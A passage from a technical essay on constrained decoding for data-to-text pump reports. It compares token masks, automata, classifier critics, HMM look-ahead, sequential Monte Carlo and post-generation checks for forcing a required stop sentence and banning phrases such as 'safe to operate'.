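| Text so far | State | Blocked next word |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration is 4.1 mm/s. | 0 | none |
| Vibration is 4.1 mm/s. The pump is | 0 | none |
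| Vibration is 4.1 mm/s. The pump is safe | 1 | none |
| Vibration is 4.1 mm/s. The pump is safe to | 2 | "operate" |
| Vibration is 4.1 mm/s. The pump is safe to run | 0 | none |

This ban can't leave the network stuck, because even in state 2 it can still generate any word but one, or end the text. But the mask blocks nothing until the report already reads "The pump is safe to", and by then almost any word that fits will give the operator the assurance the client wanted to prevent.

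### Blocking single tokens

A developer might skip the automaton and block the token "safe" throughout the report. Like a training penalty on "safe", this would also affect sentences such as "Keep a safe distance from the shaft." If the tokenizer splits "safety" into "safe" and "ty", the network can no longer write "safety valve" in the usual way. If it splits "unsafe" into "un" and "safe", the ban also makes warnings that use "unsafe" harder to write.

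The Taboo experiment by Candussio and colleagues shows roughly how many tokens such blocking can affect. Besides listing the forbidden words in a prompt, they tried two ways of blocking them. In the first, a program identified in advance every token that shared a beginning with a forbidden word or its stem, and blocked these tokens throughout generation. For Gemma 3 4B, it blocked an average of 469 of the 262,145 tokens per card. One card forbade the Italian exclamation "per la miseria", so the program blocked everything that began like "per" ("for") or "la" ("the"). This added up to 2,171 tokens, including "larghezza" ("width").

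In the second version, the program let the model finish each word and then checked whether the word's stem was forbidden. If it was, the program went back to the word's first token, blocked that token at that position only, and let the model continue. For a phrase, a program could go back to "safe" in the same way, which would let the network take the whole sentence in another direction.

None of Gemma's 194 descriptions contained a forbidden word under either version, compared with about 7% when the prompt only listed the words. With GPT-OSS-20B and reasoning, about 1.5% of descriptions still contained one under the word-by-word version. The method should allow none, so the program probably missed some cases.

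Blocking made about 6% of the descriptions switch to another language, which never happened with the prompt. GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning also included the answer more often, in 8% of descriptions when the program blocked tokens in advance and 12% with word-by-word checks, compared with 4% without any ban. People still guessed the right word from 38% of the blocked descriptions and 23% of the prompted ones, though some of that difference may come from descriptions that contained the answer.

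### How a banned phrase gets through

The three-state automaton treats each word as one token, but most vocabularies can split the same text into tokens in several ways. Koo and colleagues give the example of "foo", which can be a single token or "f" followed by "oo". If a mask blocks only the token "operate", the network can still write "oper" and then "ate", so the forbidden phrase still appears. Masking "operate" makes this more likely, because its probability goes to the remaining tokens.

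Banning a string of characters closes this gap but leaves others. The table compares an exact ban on "safe to operate" with a broader one that ignores capitalization and spacing and matches only whole words.

| Text | Exact characters | Broader ban |
|---|---|---|
| Safe to operate | passes | blocked |
| safe to operate, with a line break after "safe" | passes | blocked |
| safe to be operated | passes | passes |
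| unsafe to operate | blocked | passes |
| not safe to operate | blocked | blocked |

The broader ban blocks more text and still allows the warning "unsafe to operate", but it also blocks the warning "not safe to operate". A developer can add inflected forms such as "safe to be operated" and "safely operated" one by one, although this doesn't block a paraphrase such as "can keep running".

### Rules over characters instead of tokens

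Koo and colleagues let developers write a rule in characters and then translate it for a particular vocabulary. The phrase "safe to operate" has 15 characters, including the spaces. A character automaton counts how many of them stand at the end of the text, and reaching 15 is forbidden. For each count and each token, the program runs the token's characters through the automaton and notes where it ends up. Suppose the text ends with "safe to", so the count is 7. Many tokens include the space before the word:

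| Next token | Count afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| " operate" | 15 | blocked |
| " oper" | 12 | permitted |
| " operators" | 1 | permitted |
| " run" | 0 | permitted |

After " oper", the program blocks "ate" because that token would bring the count from 12 to 15. The count after " operators" is 1 because its final "s" could start another "safe".

The method combines the character automaton with a transducer, a machine that reads tokens and outputs their characters. Koo and colleagues prove that the combined automaton accepts a sequence of tokens exactly when the resulting text obeys the rule. A developer therefore doesn't have to list every way of splitting the text into tokens.

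Allowing only one standard split of each text into tokens would also close the gap, but it can change which text is most probable. In an invented example by Koo and colleagues, a model gives "foo(123)" a total probability of 0.6 over two splits, and "bar(456)" 0.4. If the program permits only tokens that stop at the brackets, "foo(123)" keeps 0.2 and "bar(456)" keeps 0.3, so "bar(456)" becomes more probable. *Weave of Formal Thought* (2026) also treats the mismatch between tokens and the units of a formal language as a main source of errors.

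Translating a complicated rule took a few milliseconds, and applying the mask took microseconds per token, far less time than running the network. In a test with science questions, Gemma 2B followed a required answer format in 9% of responses and Gemma 7B in 65%. With the mask, both reached 100%.

### Forcing a sentence into a field

A mask can also force text, by blocking everything else. Blocking the end of the report until the stop sentence has appeared might only make the network ramble, so it's safer to fix the sentence's position. The developer divides the report into named fields and describes them in a schema, usually for JSON, a common format for structured data:

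> readings: free text
> required_action: exactly "Stop the pump before inspection."
> remarks: free text

In the middle field, the mask permits only tokens that continue the stop sentence. If "Stop" is the only permitted token and the network gives it a probability of 0.001, rescaling gives 0.001 / 0.001 = 1, so the sentence appears however low its original probability. Ordinary code checks the trigger, uses a schema without the middle field for healthy pumps, and joins the fields into a report.

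XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage* describes how to combine rules that force and forbid text in an open-source program. One setting requires an exact string, and another allows free text that excludes certain strings. The developer can therefore force the stop sentence in one field and ban "safe to operate" in the others.

The order of the fields matters because the network's output depends on what it has already written. Putting the stop sentence before the remarks makes them more likely to agree with it, but the mask doesn't ensure that they do.

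Required fields can also cause errors. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* warns that a model always tries to fill in the schema and may invent content if the input is unrelated to it. If the data contain no estimate of the bearing's remaining life, requiring a field for it would encourage the kind of invention that the bearing-fault study found. The developer can allow that field to be empty.

### What hosted services offer in 2026

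OpenAI and Anthropic both let developers send a schema with a request and fix a field to one value. However, Anthropic's *Structured outputs* warns that the output's capitalization may differ from the schema's, typically in the first letter of a word after a space, without causing an error. A report could therefore contain "Stop the Pump before inspection." Both companies also say the output may not match the schema if the model refuses the request for safety reasons or the response reaches its length limit, so developers still need to check the text and have a fallback.

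Bans are more awkward because programmers usually write them with a lookahead, which Anthropic does not support. In `^(?!.*safe to operate).*$`, for example, the lookahead is the part in brackets, and it rejects any text that contains the phrase. The same ban can be written without a lookahead, since every finite automaton has an equivalent regular expression, but the result soon becomes unreadable. Banning just the two letters "ab" takes `([^a]|a+[^ab])*a*`, and a phrase of 15 characters takes a far longer expression. A program can generate the expression, though Anthropic may reject one that is too complex.

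OpenAI also accepts grammars, which can describe more complicated structures than regular expressions. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, they apply to the text a model passes to a tool. To use one for a report, a developer could define a tool called "publish_report" and take the report from its input. These grammars don't support lookaheads either. OpenAI recommends keeping them simple, because a model may otherwise produce long or repetitive text that satisfies the grammar but is wrong. Databricks' *Structured outputs*, which covers hosted open models, rules out regular expressions in schemas.

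The traditional control for single tokens is logit bias, which adds a fixed amount to a token's score and can make the token practically impossible to generate. *OpenAI chat completions*, an unofficial reference, lists logit bias as unsupported on OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2. Access to token probabilities is also limited. According to an error message quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models don't provide them. Another user reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models return probabilities when reasoning is switched off, but not when a schema is in use.

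A developer who wants to apply a custom mask, or go back and block a word as in the Taboo experiment, therefore generally needs to run an open model on their own machines. Besides XGrammar, they can use grammars in llama.cpp, a program for running such models. Its *GBNF Guide* describes these grammars. Hugging Face's *Guidance* documents support for schemas and regular expressions in the company's server software.

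### Banning a meaning with a classifier

An automaton can't recognise every way of saying that a pump may run. A classifier, a network trained to sort texts into categories, may recognise many of them. In critic-driven decoding, a classifier called the critic judges the text after each possible next token. Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, used it against statements that the data don't support. Their method ranks each token by:

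> score = log p(token | data, text so far) + weight × log p(text matches data | data, text with token)

With a weight of 1, this amounts to multiplying the two probabilities. Suppose a report on an overheated bearing has reached "The pump", and the network gives "can" 0.6 and "must" 0.4. The critic estimates the probability that the text still matches the data at 0.1 with "can" and 0.9 with "must". The products are 0.06 and 0.36, so "must" scores higher.

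Lango and Dušek trained the critic using the beginnings of human-written texts as good examples. They made bad examples in five ways. The simplest was to replace the last word with a random one from another text. The generator was BART-base, a small language model, fine-tuned on WebNLG, a dataset of short factual descriptions. Five experts then looked for errors in 100 texts from each system.

| Texts with the error, in % | No critic | Critic trained on random words | Critic trained on the generator's likely words |
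|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported facts | 40 | 30 | 37 |
| Missing information | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Poor grammar or hard to read | 20 | 17 | 21 |
| Repetition | 8 | 4 | 7 |

The critic trained on random words reduced unsupported facts without making the texts less fluent. The one trained on the generator's likely words helped little, perhaps because many of those words were correct. With 100 texts per system, a drop from 40 to 30 could partly be chance. On the whole test set, automatically measured accuracy rose from 0.841 without a critic to 0.855 with this one, and to 0.868 with a version that also learned from wrong sentences. The critic slowed decoding, even though it judged only the most probable tokens at each step.

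A pump client would need a different critic, because "can keep running" may well match the data when all the readings are normal, but the client still doesn't want to publish it. The developer would have to collect reports that give this assurance and reports that don't, and also train the critic on partial texts, which are hard to judge because "The pump can" may continue with "keep running" or "fail without warning". Lango and Dušek found their critic unreliable at the start of a text and increased its weight gradually over the first five tokens.

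The ban remains soft even when the critic is right. If the network gives "can" 0.95 and "must" 0.05 in the example above, the products are 0.095 and 0.045, so "can" still scores higher. The developer could instead block every token that the critic scores below some threshold. That would strictly exclude low-scoring tokens, but it wouldn't guarantee that the text avoids the forbidden meaning, because the critic makes errors. The critic trained on random words was 97% accurate on artificial examples. At that rate, it would misclassify about two tokens in a 60-token report, sometimes allowing a false assurance and sometimes penalizing a correct warning. Decoding also favours tokens with a high critic score, so the false assurances most likely to get through are the ones the critic misclassifies as harmless.

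Candussio and colleagues tried to suppress concepts inside the network instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal state into separate features, to find the feature most active for each forbidden word. During generation, they pushed the state away from those features. Only 56% of Gemma's descriptions followed the rules, compared with 34% without a ban. Of the descriptions that people tried to guess from, 45% switched to another language.

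## Sampling from the model's distribution under a rule

Suppose that a network wrote a million reports on the same pump readings and somebody threw away every report that broke the client's rule. The remaining reports would all obey the rule and would otherwise read as the network normally writes. If one permitted report had been twice as probable as another, it would still be twice as probable. This ideal is a conditional distribution, written p(text | rule):

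> p(text | rule) = p(text) / p(rule) if the text obeys the rule, and 0 if it doesn't

Here p(rule) is the share of the network's texts that obey the rule. Every probability also depends on the data, which the formulas omit for brevity.

Rejection sampling, which discards drafts until one passes, draws from exactly this distribution and takes 1 / p(rule) drafts on average. A network that includes the stop sentence in 40% of reports needs 2.5 drafts on average, but one that includes it in one report out of 10,000 needs 10,000. The method is far too slow for restrictive rules and long texts, as Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to sample from the same distribution one token at a time.

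### The step formula

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each next token under the rule:

> p(next token | text so far, rule) = p(next token | text so far) × p(rule | text so far, next token) / p(rule | text so far)

The first factor is the network's usual probability for the token. The second is the completion probability, the chance that the finished text will obey the rule if the network adds this token and then continues without the rule. The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so a program can multiply the two factors and rescale the results so they add up to one.

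Multiplying these step probabilities over a whole text gives the ideal distribution. The completion probability in each numerator cancels the one in the next denominator, which leaves p(text) / p(rule).

A mask replaces the completion probability with 0 if no continuation can satisfy the rule and with 1 otherwise, even if the network would almost never generate a continuation that satisfies it.

### How a mask distorts the text

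Suppose a text has two tokens, each either A or B, and a rule requires it to end in B. The network generates A as the first token with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. After A, it generates B with probability 0.01. After B, it generates B with probability 0.5.

| Text | Probability without the rule | Exact probability under the rule | Probability with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.009 / 0.059 ≈ 15% | 90% |
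| BB | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.050 | 0.050 / 0.059 ≈ 85% | 10% |

B can follow either opening token, so the mask allows both, and the network opens with A 90% of the time. It then has to write B. The exact method opens with A much less often because A rarely leads to B.

In a pump report, A could be a reassuring sentence and B a warning. With the mask, nine out of ten reports would give the reassuring sentence and end with the warning, even though the network assigns this combination less than a fifth of the probability it assigns to two warnings.

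Park and colleagues found a similar effect in a real model. They asked Mixtral 8x7B for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and it complied about 90% of the time. They then applied a mask that allowed only 00000 or five-digit strings beginning with 1. With the mask, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model generated 0 as its first digit about half the time, and the mask then forced it to complete the string as 00000.

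A mask can also let the network postpone a requirement until it no longer fits the text. In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) required a sentence ending in "in the park". A program that only masks tokens attached the phrase to an unrelated fragment, ending with "an heavily secured.in the park". In *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, one rule required the same word before and after "and". With the mask, the network wrote a good sentence about an actress curling her hair, then repeated "end" dozens of times and added "and uses" close to the length limit.

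An ordinary mask may even fail to enforce the requirement, because it checks only whether some continuation, of any length, could obey the rule. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B write function calls (structured requests to other software) of up to 128 tokens. With ordinary masks, between 95% and 99% of outputs met the required format. With a stricter mask that also counted the remaining tokens, all of them did. But if the stop sentence has six tokens, such a mask might do nothing until six tokens are left and then force "Stop" into the middle of another sentence.

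Masks do not cause this distortion when the required sentence comes first. Every permitted report then begins with the same words, and the network generates the rest with its usual probabilities, so the reports follow p(text | rule) exactly. This is a good reason to put the stop sentence at the top of the report if the client allows it.

Bans are affected too. In the earlier masking example, the network gave "operate" 0.80 and "run" 0.15 after "safe to". Suppose that after "The pump is" it writes "safe to" half the time and "running hot" the other half. Without a ban, "safe to run" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. Masking "operate" raises this to 0.375. Exact sampling raises it only to 0.125, because 80% of the texts containing "safe to" break the ban, so "safe to" is sampled less often. The operator still reads this unwanted assurance more often than without the ban.

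### Why nobody can calculate it exactly

The two-token example needs only one probability for each opening. With 40 tokens left and a vocabulary of 50,000, the completion probability is a sum over 50,000⁴⁰ (about 10¹⁸⁸) possible continuations.

Sums of this size are manageable if many continuations share the same intermediate results. In a large language model they don't, because each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, note that the calculation is often intractable even for a rule as simple as requiring a keyword at the end of a sentence. According to *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), such probabilities are often provably hard even to approximate. Some cases are still easy, such as a required opening sentence, but no method can be both fast and exact for every network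 and rule unless some widely believed assumptions in computer science are wrong.

### Looking ahead with a simpler model

One workaround is to calculate the completion probability in a simpler model that approximates the network. The 2023 paper introduced GeLaTo, which does this with a hidden Markov model (HMM). At each step, an HMM is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. That state alone determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state.

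A program can therefore work backwards from the end of the text. Suppose that a small HMM has two hidden states, "calm" and "alarm". It stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. It then writes a token, which is STOP with probability 0.01 in the calm state and 0.5 in the alarm state. The rule requires at least one STOP. If the HMM is calm, hasn't written STOP and has one token left, the completion probability is:

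> 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059

The program uses the results for one remaining token to calculate those for two, and so on:

| Tokens left | Completion probability if calm | Completion probability if in alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.66 |

For a complete sentence, the table also needs a column for each state of the automaton that tracks the rule. The six-token stop sentence needs seven states. With 32,768 hidden states and 40 tokens left, the table has about nine million entries, which a computer can easily store.

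Developers first sample many texts from the language model and train the HMM on them. During generation, the language model supplies the usual token probabilities and the HMM supplies the completion probabilities. If a token makes the rule impossible to meet, its completion probability is exactly zero, so even an HMM that imitates the language model poorly can't break the rule, though it can make the wording worse. A new rule requires a new table but no further training.

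GeLaTo handled only required keywords. Ctrl-G, its successor from the 2024 paper, accepts any rule that a deterministic automaton can express. A deterministic automaton is in exactly one state at a time, like the three-state machine for "safe to operate".

Zhang and colleagues tested Ctrl-G on story passages, with a language model of 7 billion parameters and an HMM of about 2 billion. The system had to continue a passage or fill a gap in it, and some tasks required one to three given phrases, a certain number of words, or both. People rated the texts from 1 to 5 without knowing the rules.

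| Result | GPT-4, continuing | Ctrl-G, continuing | GPT-4, filling a gap | Ctrl-G, filling a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality without these rules | 4.48 | 4.13 | 3.79 | 3.77 |
| Quality with phrases and length | 4.26 | 3.96 | 3.10 | 3.59 |
| Outputs that met both rules | 59% | 100% | 27% | 100% |

The rules lowered Ctrl-G's quality by less than 0.2 points. GPT-4 received the rules only in a prompt, and newer models follow such prompts much better, so GPT-4's success rates are weak evidence of what a client could expect today.

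### Making the imitation more sensitive to context

An HMM has to compress everything written so far into its hidden state, so it loses a lot of information. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, give the example of a text that begins "they fired the coach after just one". "Season" is a likely next word, but an ordinary HMM makes almost the same predictions if "employee" replaces "coach".

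Learning to Look Ahead (LTLA) uses the language model's internal state to estimate the HMM's hidden state, and the HMM then looks ahead as before. This reduced the HMM's perplexity by roughly 10–15% overall and by 60% for the next token, where context matters most.

LTLA was tested on CommonGen, a task in which a system writes a sentence from three to five keywords, such as "car", "snow" and "drive". All the methods in the table used GPT-2 Large. FUDGE trains a classifier to predict whether a text will meet the rule.

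| Method | Sentences with all keywords | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 47.0% | 24.6 |
| NeuroLogic with look-ahead | 98.8% | 28.2 |
| Ordinary HMM | 100% | 29.0 |
| LTLA | 100% | 32.1 |

Both HMM methods reach 100% because they guarantee the keywords. The improvement in quality is less clear. Ctrl-G had already scored 31.5 on the same test with a larger HMM, and LTLA led by smaller margins in some additional comparisons. LTLA used beam search and selected the sentence with the highest probability under the language model, so the test doesn't measure how well it reproduces the full distribution p(text | rule).

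The same look-ahead can discourage a meaning if a classifier replaces the automaton. *TRACE Back from the Future* does this with an ordinary HMM. In a test on GPT-2, a measure of toxic output fell from 0.254 to 0.016 with the ordinary HMM and to 0.015 with LTLA, which made generation 14% slower. As with critic-driven decoding, the constraint is soft. The toxicity classifier adds up a separate contribution from each token, so a similar one for pump reports would probably struggle to tell "safe to operate" from "not safe to operate".

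### Weighting many drafts

Sequential Monte Carlo doesn't need an imitation of the network. It writes many drafts in parallel and corrects the mask's bias by copying some and dropping others. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, applied it to large language models and put its cost close to that of beam search. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) combines it with masks. In its basic form, each step has three parts:

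1. Extend every draft by one permitted token.
2. Give each draft a weight equal to the total probability that the network assigned to permitted tokens at this step.
3. Draw a new set of drafts from the old ones in proportion to these weights. A draft can be drawn several times or not at all.

In the two-token example, 100 drafts would typically include 90 that begin with A and ten that begin with B. All of them must continue with B. The network gave this token a probability of 0.01 after A and 0.5 after B, so the drafts have these total weights:

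- AB: 90 × 0.01 = 0.9
- BB: 10 × 0.5 = 5.0

The new set therefore contains about 15% AB and 85% BB, which matches the exact answer.

With only four drafts, there is a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that all begin with A. The method then has no draft beginning with B to copy, and every result is AB. Its output distribution approaches the exact one as the number of drafts grows, but a developer can't easily tell how many drafts are enough for a long report.

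Dang and colleagues reduced the number of drafts needed by using an HMM at the first step to extend drafts more carefully, so that fewer went wrong. On function calls, four drafts with their largest HMM gave the right answer 70.5% of the time, compared with 69.7% for 16 drafts with an ordinary mask. But this HMM made generation about ten times slower than unconstrained writing, while the mask slowed it by only 8%, so needing fewer drafts doesn't necessarily save time. With a single draft on a database-query task, the HMM version scored 56.2%, lower than the mask's 59.8%.

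Other methods learn from one complete draft at a time. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts with an ordinary mask and records how much probability each draft lost to blocked tokens. In the binary example, after generating 00000, ASAp is less likely to open the next draft with 0, because that opening almost never leads to a permitted string. But *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp has to find each kind of error separately, which can make it about as slow as rejection sampling when there are many kinds.

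*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) instead revises a complete text repeatedly, using Markov chain Monte Carlo. According to *TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025), all three approaches converge to the exact distribution. Sequential Monte Carlo suits graphics processors but needs more memory, while the other two let a developer stop whenever time runs out.

### Rules that need larger automata

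Some rules are short to state but need a very large deterministic automaton. Suppose a client has 20 fault codes and wants at least one of them to appear both before and after the heading "Actions". A deterministic automaton needs a separate state for each combination of codes that may have appeared before the heading, and there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. A nondeterministic automaton can follow several possibilities at once, so its size grows only in proportion to the number of codes.

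However, the same text can take several routes through a nondeterministic automaton, so adding up the routes would count it more than once. Counting exactly how many permitted texts have a given length is #P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in a large class of counting problems. Fast methods can still estimate the count to any chosen accuracy.

NFA-LM, the method in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, uses such an estimate with an HMM. In the comparison below, each system attempted 500 tasks with difficult keyword rules. All but GPT-5.6 Luna used Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model.

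| Method | Tasks completed | Average time in seconds | Quality, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, prompt only | 61.2% | 1.9 | 2.93 |
| Gemma, prompt only | 45.4% | 1.0 | 2.70 |
| Gemma with XGrammar's mask | 100% | 2.5 | 1.84 |
| Gemma with Ctrl-G | 43.4% | 155.6 | 2.71 |
| Gemma with NFA-LM | 100% | 28.5 | 2.48 |

Only the mask and NFA-LM completed every task, so their quality scores are the fairest to compare. Each other system's score covers only the tasks it completed, which may have been easier. Ctrl-G failed because its automata were too large for the time or memory available. GPT-5.6 Luna also judged the quality of all the texts, including its own.

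The stop sentence needs only seven states, so the pump client would gain nothing from a nondeterministic automaton. It would also gain nothing from the system that Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026) developed in *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* for rules about nested structures, such as matching brackets. That system calculates completion probabilities in an HMM for a large class of programming-language grammars, in time that grows polynomially with the length of the text rather than exponentially, as in the earlier approach. Scribner and colleagues tested the calculation only on balanced brackets and tiny HMMs, and have yet to solve the mismatch between a grammar's symbols and a language model's tokens.

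*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) corrects a mask with small models that estimate the completion probability from the next token and, in the fuller versions, the state of the program that checks the grammar. The models were trained on 1,000 texts per grammar, each marked as valid or invalid. In the paper's illustration, a rule permits 17 equally probable strings, but only one begins with 0. A mask produces that string half the time, and the ideal correction brings it back to one time in 17. On real grammars, the best version's KL divergence from the target distribution was up to 113 times smaller than the mask's, and the correction added almost no time. But each new grammar needs its own training data, and if the network almost never satisfies a rule, few of the examples would be valid.

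### What the guarantees cover

GeLaTo, Ctrl-G and LTLA guarantee that the report will follow the rule and include the stop sentence, provided that the automaton is right and some permitted text fits within the length limit. They do not guarantee that the rest of the report will read well. None of them limits how far the wording can drift from p(text | rule), because this depends on how well the HMM approximates the network. Sequential Monte Carlo is guaranteed to match that distribution, but only in the limit of infinitely many drafts.

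NFA-LM gives a numerical bound on how far the output's distribution can be from the one an exact calculation in the HMM would give. It doesn't bound the difference from the language model's own distribution. The bound is also too loose to be useful at the settings in the experiment. It equals the text's length times the permitted error, or 64 × 0.1 = 6.4 for the longest texts, but the difference can never exceed 1. However, the largest error in the 232 tasks that the researchers could check was only about one-thirtieth of the permitted error.

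None of these experiments involved data-to-text reports. The HMM methods were used to write sentences from keywords, edit stories, and produce function calls and database queries. The quality scores measured fluency or similarity to human-written sentences, and a pump report can score well on both while giving the wrong temperature.

Exact sampling could make some factual errors harder to notice. Suppose a faulty trigger requires a warning at the end of a report on a healthy pump. In the two-token example, A is a true statement that the readings are normal, and B is a false warning. The mask usually produces the true statement followed by the false warning, and an operator may spot the contradiction. Exact sampling produces two false warnings 85% of the time, because the model is more likely to produce a false warning after another false warning than after the true statement.

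If the bearing is overheating, the same effect is useful. A network that wrongly treats 96 °C as normal would usually begin with a false reassurance. Conditioning on the stop sentence makes it more likely to begin with a correct warning. In both cases, the method fits the rest of the report to the required sentence, so the report's accuracy depends on whether the trigger is right.

Like a custom mask, an HMM or sequential Monte Carlo usually requires an open model. The HMM also takes preparation. For Llama 3.1 8B, Dang and colleagues needed about two hours on a graphics processor to generate two million training texts and up to three more hours to train the HMM. Rejection sampling needs no preparation and also works with hosted models. If the network already obeys the client's rule in most reports, rejection sampling is the simplest method and the only exact one.

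## Inserting, checking and replacing text outside the model

The pump client can have both verbatim rules without any change to the network's probabilities. Ordinary code takes the finished draft, adds the required sentence and searches for the forbidden phrase:

1. The network writes a draft from the readings.
2. If the temperature exceeds the limit, the code adds "Stop the pump before inspection." as a separate paragraph at the end.
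3. The code searches the whole text for "safe to operate" and rejects the text if it finds the phrase.
4. Otherwise, the code publishes the text unchanged.

Every published report has passed through steps 2 and 3, and nothing alters it afterwards. Every report on an overheated bearing therefore contains the stop sentence, and no report contains the banned string, so both rules are hard constraints. This is true whatever the network writes, so it still holds after a change of model, and the method works with hosted services. A line that belongs in every report, like the BBC's note about automation, doesn't need the comparison in step 2.

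The search has to be the last step before publication. If another program adds the footer "Pumps are safe to operate only below 90 °C" after the search, the published report breaks the ban even though the draft passed.

### Fitting the sentence into the report

The network doesn't know what the code will add. If it treats 96 °C as normal, the published report may end like this:

> No action is needed.
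>
> Stop the pump before inspection.

This report satisfies both rules, but an operator can't tell which line to follow. The string search misses "No action is needed" and any other paraphrase.

A less serious problem is repetition. The network may already have written "Shut the pump down before you inspect it", so the operator reads the same instruction twice. It's safer to insert the stop sentence in a fixed place every time and accept an occasional repetition than to skip the insertion when the draft already contains the sentence word for word. The draft could quote the sentence only to cancel it, as in "The usual instruction, 'Stop the pump before inspection.', does not apply here."

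Developers can reduce both problems by telling the network which sentence the report will contain and asking it to describe only the readings. Putting the stop sentence first also helps, as it does with a forced field, but neither measure guarantees that the generated text will agree with that sentence. Placing the sentence on a separate line headed "Required action" avoids an awkward interruption in the middle of a paragraph.

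The guarantee also depends on the trigger. If the sensor fails, the program may store the missing temperature as NaN ("not a number"), a special value in many programming languages. The comparison NaN > 90 is false, so the code leaves out the stop sentence without an error message. The same happens if the temperature arrives in Celsius and the limit is in Fahrenheit, because a reading of 96 is below a limit of 194.

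Missing data therefore need their own rule. *EpiGuard* (2026) describes a system for infectious-disease warnings that has three report templates, for cases where evidence is absent, sparse or abundant. Code selects the template and checks the fields; the risk level, for example, must be one of four permitted words. The system produces the final report only after every check has passed. A pump system could have a template stating that the temperature is unknown.

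### Rejecting a draft and asking for another

When the search finds "safe to operate", the code can discard the whole draft and generate a new one, which avoids the information loss caused by deleting only the sentence that contains the phrase. Deleting "Vibration is 4.1 mm/s, so the pump is safe to operate" also removes a reading, and deleting "The pump is not safe to operate" removes a warning.

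Generating drafts until one passes a check is rejection sampling. If each draft passes independently with probability p, the system needs 1/p drafts on average, and the probability that none of the first k passes is (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Share of drafts that pass (p) | Average number of drafts | No acceptable draft after five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1.02 | about 3 in a billion |
| 0.50 | 2 | 3% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 77% |

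The same overall pass rate can lead to very different numbers of extra drafts. Suppose 98% of first drafts pass at a plant that issues 10,000 reports a year. If every set of readings has the same pass rate, the plant needs about 200 extra drafts. If instead 9,790 sets of readings always produce an acceptable draft and the other 210 do so only 5% of the time, the overall rate is still 98%, but the plant needs about 4,000 extra drafts. With a limit of five attempts per report, about 160 of those 210 reports would have no acceptable draft.

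Developers should therefore measure the pass rate separately for each input. *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (2025) does this for a language model that modifies industrial robot programs. The researchers generated ten outputs per input and used a rule-based program to count how many were correct. They also counted the inputs with at least one correct output, which indicates how far regeneration could help. Regeneration needs some randomness, since greedy decoding would normally repeat the rejected draft.

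### Falling back on a template

A system needs a fallback for when it runs out of attempts. *Best Practices for Data-Efficient Modeling in NLG* (Arun, Batra and colleagues, 2020) describes one in a Facebook system that answers questions about the weather, the time, alarms and reminders. The system uses the trees and labelled brackets from Facebook's earlier weather system. The network writes its answer with the brackets, and code compares them with the input tree, ignoring the order of parts at the same level. If a bracket is missing or doesn't belong, the system discards the answer and uses a template, which is correct but may sound less natural.

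Trained on all the data, a small network passed the check on 100% of test questions about the time, 99.8% about alarms, 99.3% about reminders and 91.4% about the weather. A system with that weather model would use a template for about one answer in 12.

In the researchers' experience, every answer that failed the check was wrong, but some that passed were also unacceptable. For example, some answers about the time could pass with the wrong tense. One reminder model's answers passed the check on 96.3% of the test set, but the researchers judged only 84% of its answers to 150 especially difficult inputs acceptable, largely because it changed the order of the content. The system didn't replace these faulty answers with templates because it uses templates only when the check fails.

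Arun and colleagues also found a reason not to retry too often. When they used a large model to produce training examples, they ran beam search and kept the first answer that passed the check. With larger beams, answers from further down the list often passed but were wrong. The same can happen with regeneration. If, for some unusual readings, 90% of drafts fail the check, 5% are correct, and 5% are wrong in a way the check misses, regeneration takes ten drafts on average and half the reports it accepts are wrong. After one or two failures, a template is the better choice.

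Reiter discussed the system on his blog in December 2020. He praised the engineering and called the fallback sensible for consumer products, where occasional errors are acceptable. He didn't think it would work in his own field, where very high accuracy is essential. He pointed out that the bracket check mainly finds wrong names and numbers and misses errors of context, and said he had seen no formal test of how many errors it catches. He also assumed that the system was not yet in use, but a commenter wrote under the post that similar models were already in production.

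A fault-critical pump report falls on the strict side of Reiter's distinction. Its two verbatim rules are easier to check than the accuracy of a whole answer, so falling back to a template can guarantee them if the template obeys both. Reiter's objection still applies to everything else the network writes. The client also has to maintain a template for every situation in which a draft might fail, which is much of the work the network was supposed to save.

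### Correcting a draft in a loop

A system can also keep the draft and have the model correct it until it passes a check in code. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq et al., 2026) tests such a loop on English reading passages at five levels of difficulty. Each level is a range of US school grades, such as 8 to 10. A passage's grade is the average of four readability formulas, which estimate it from features such as sentence length.

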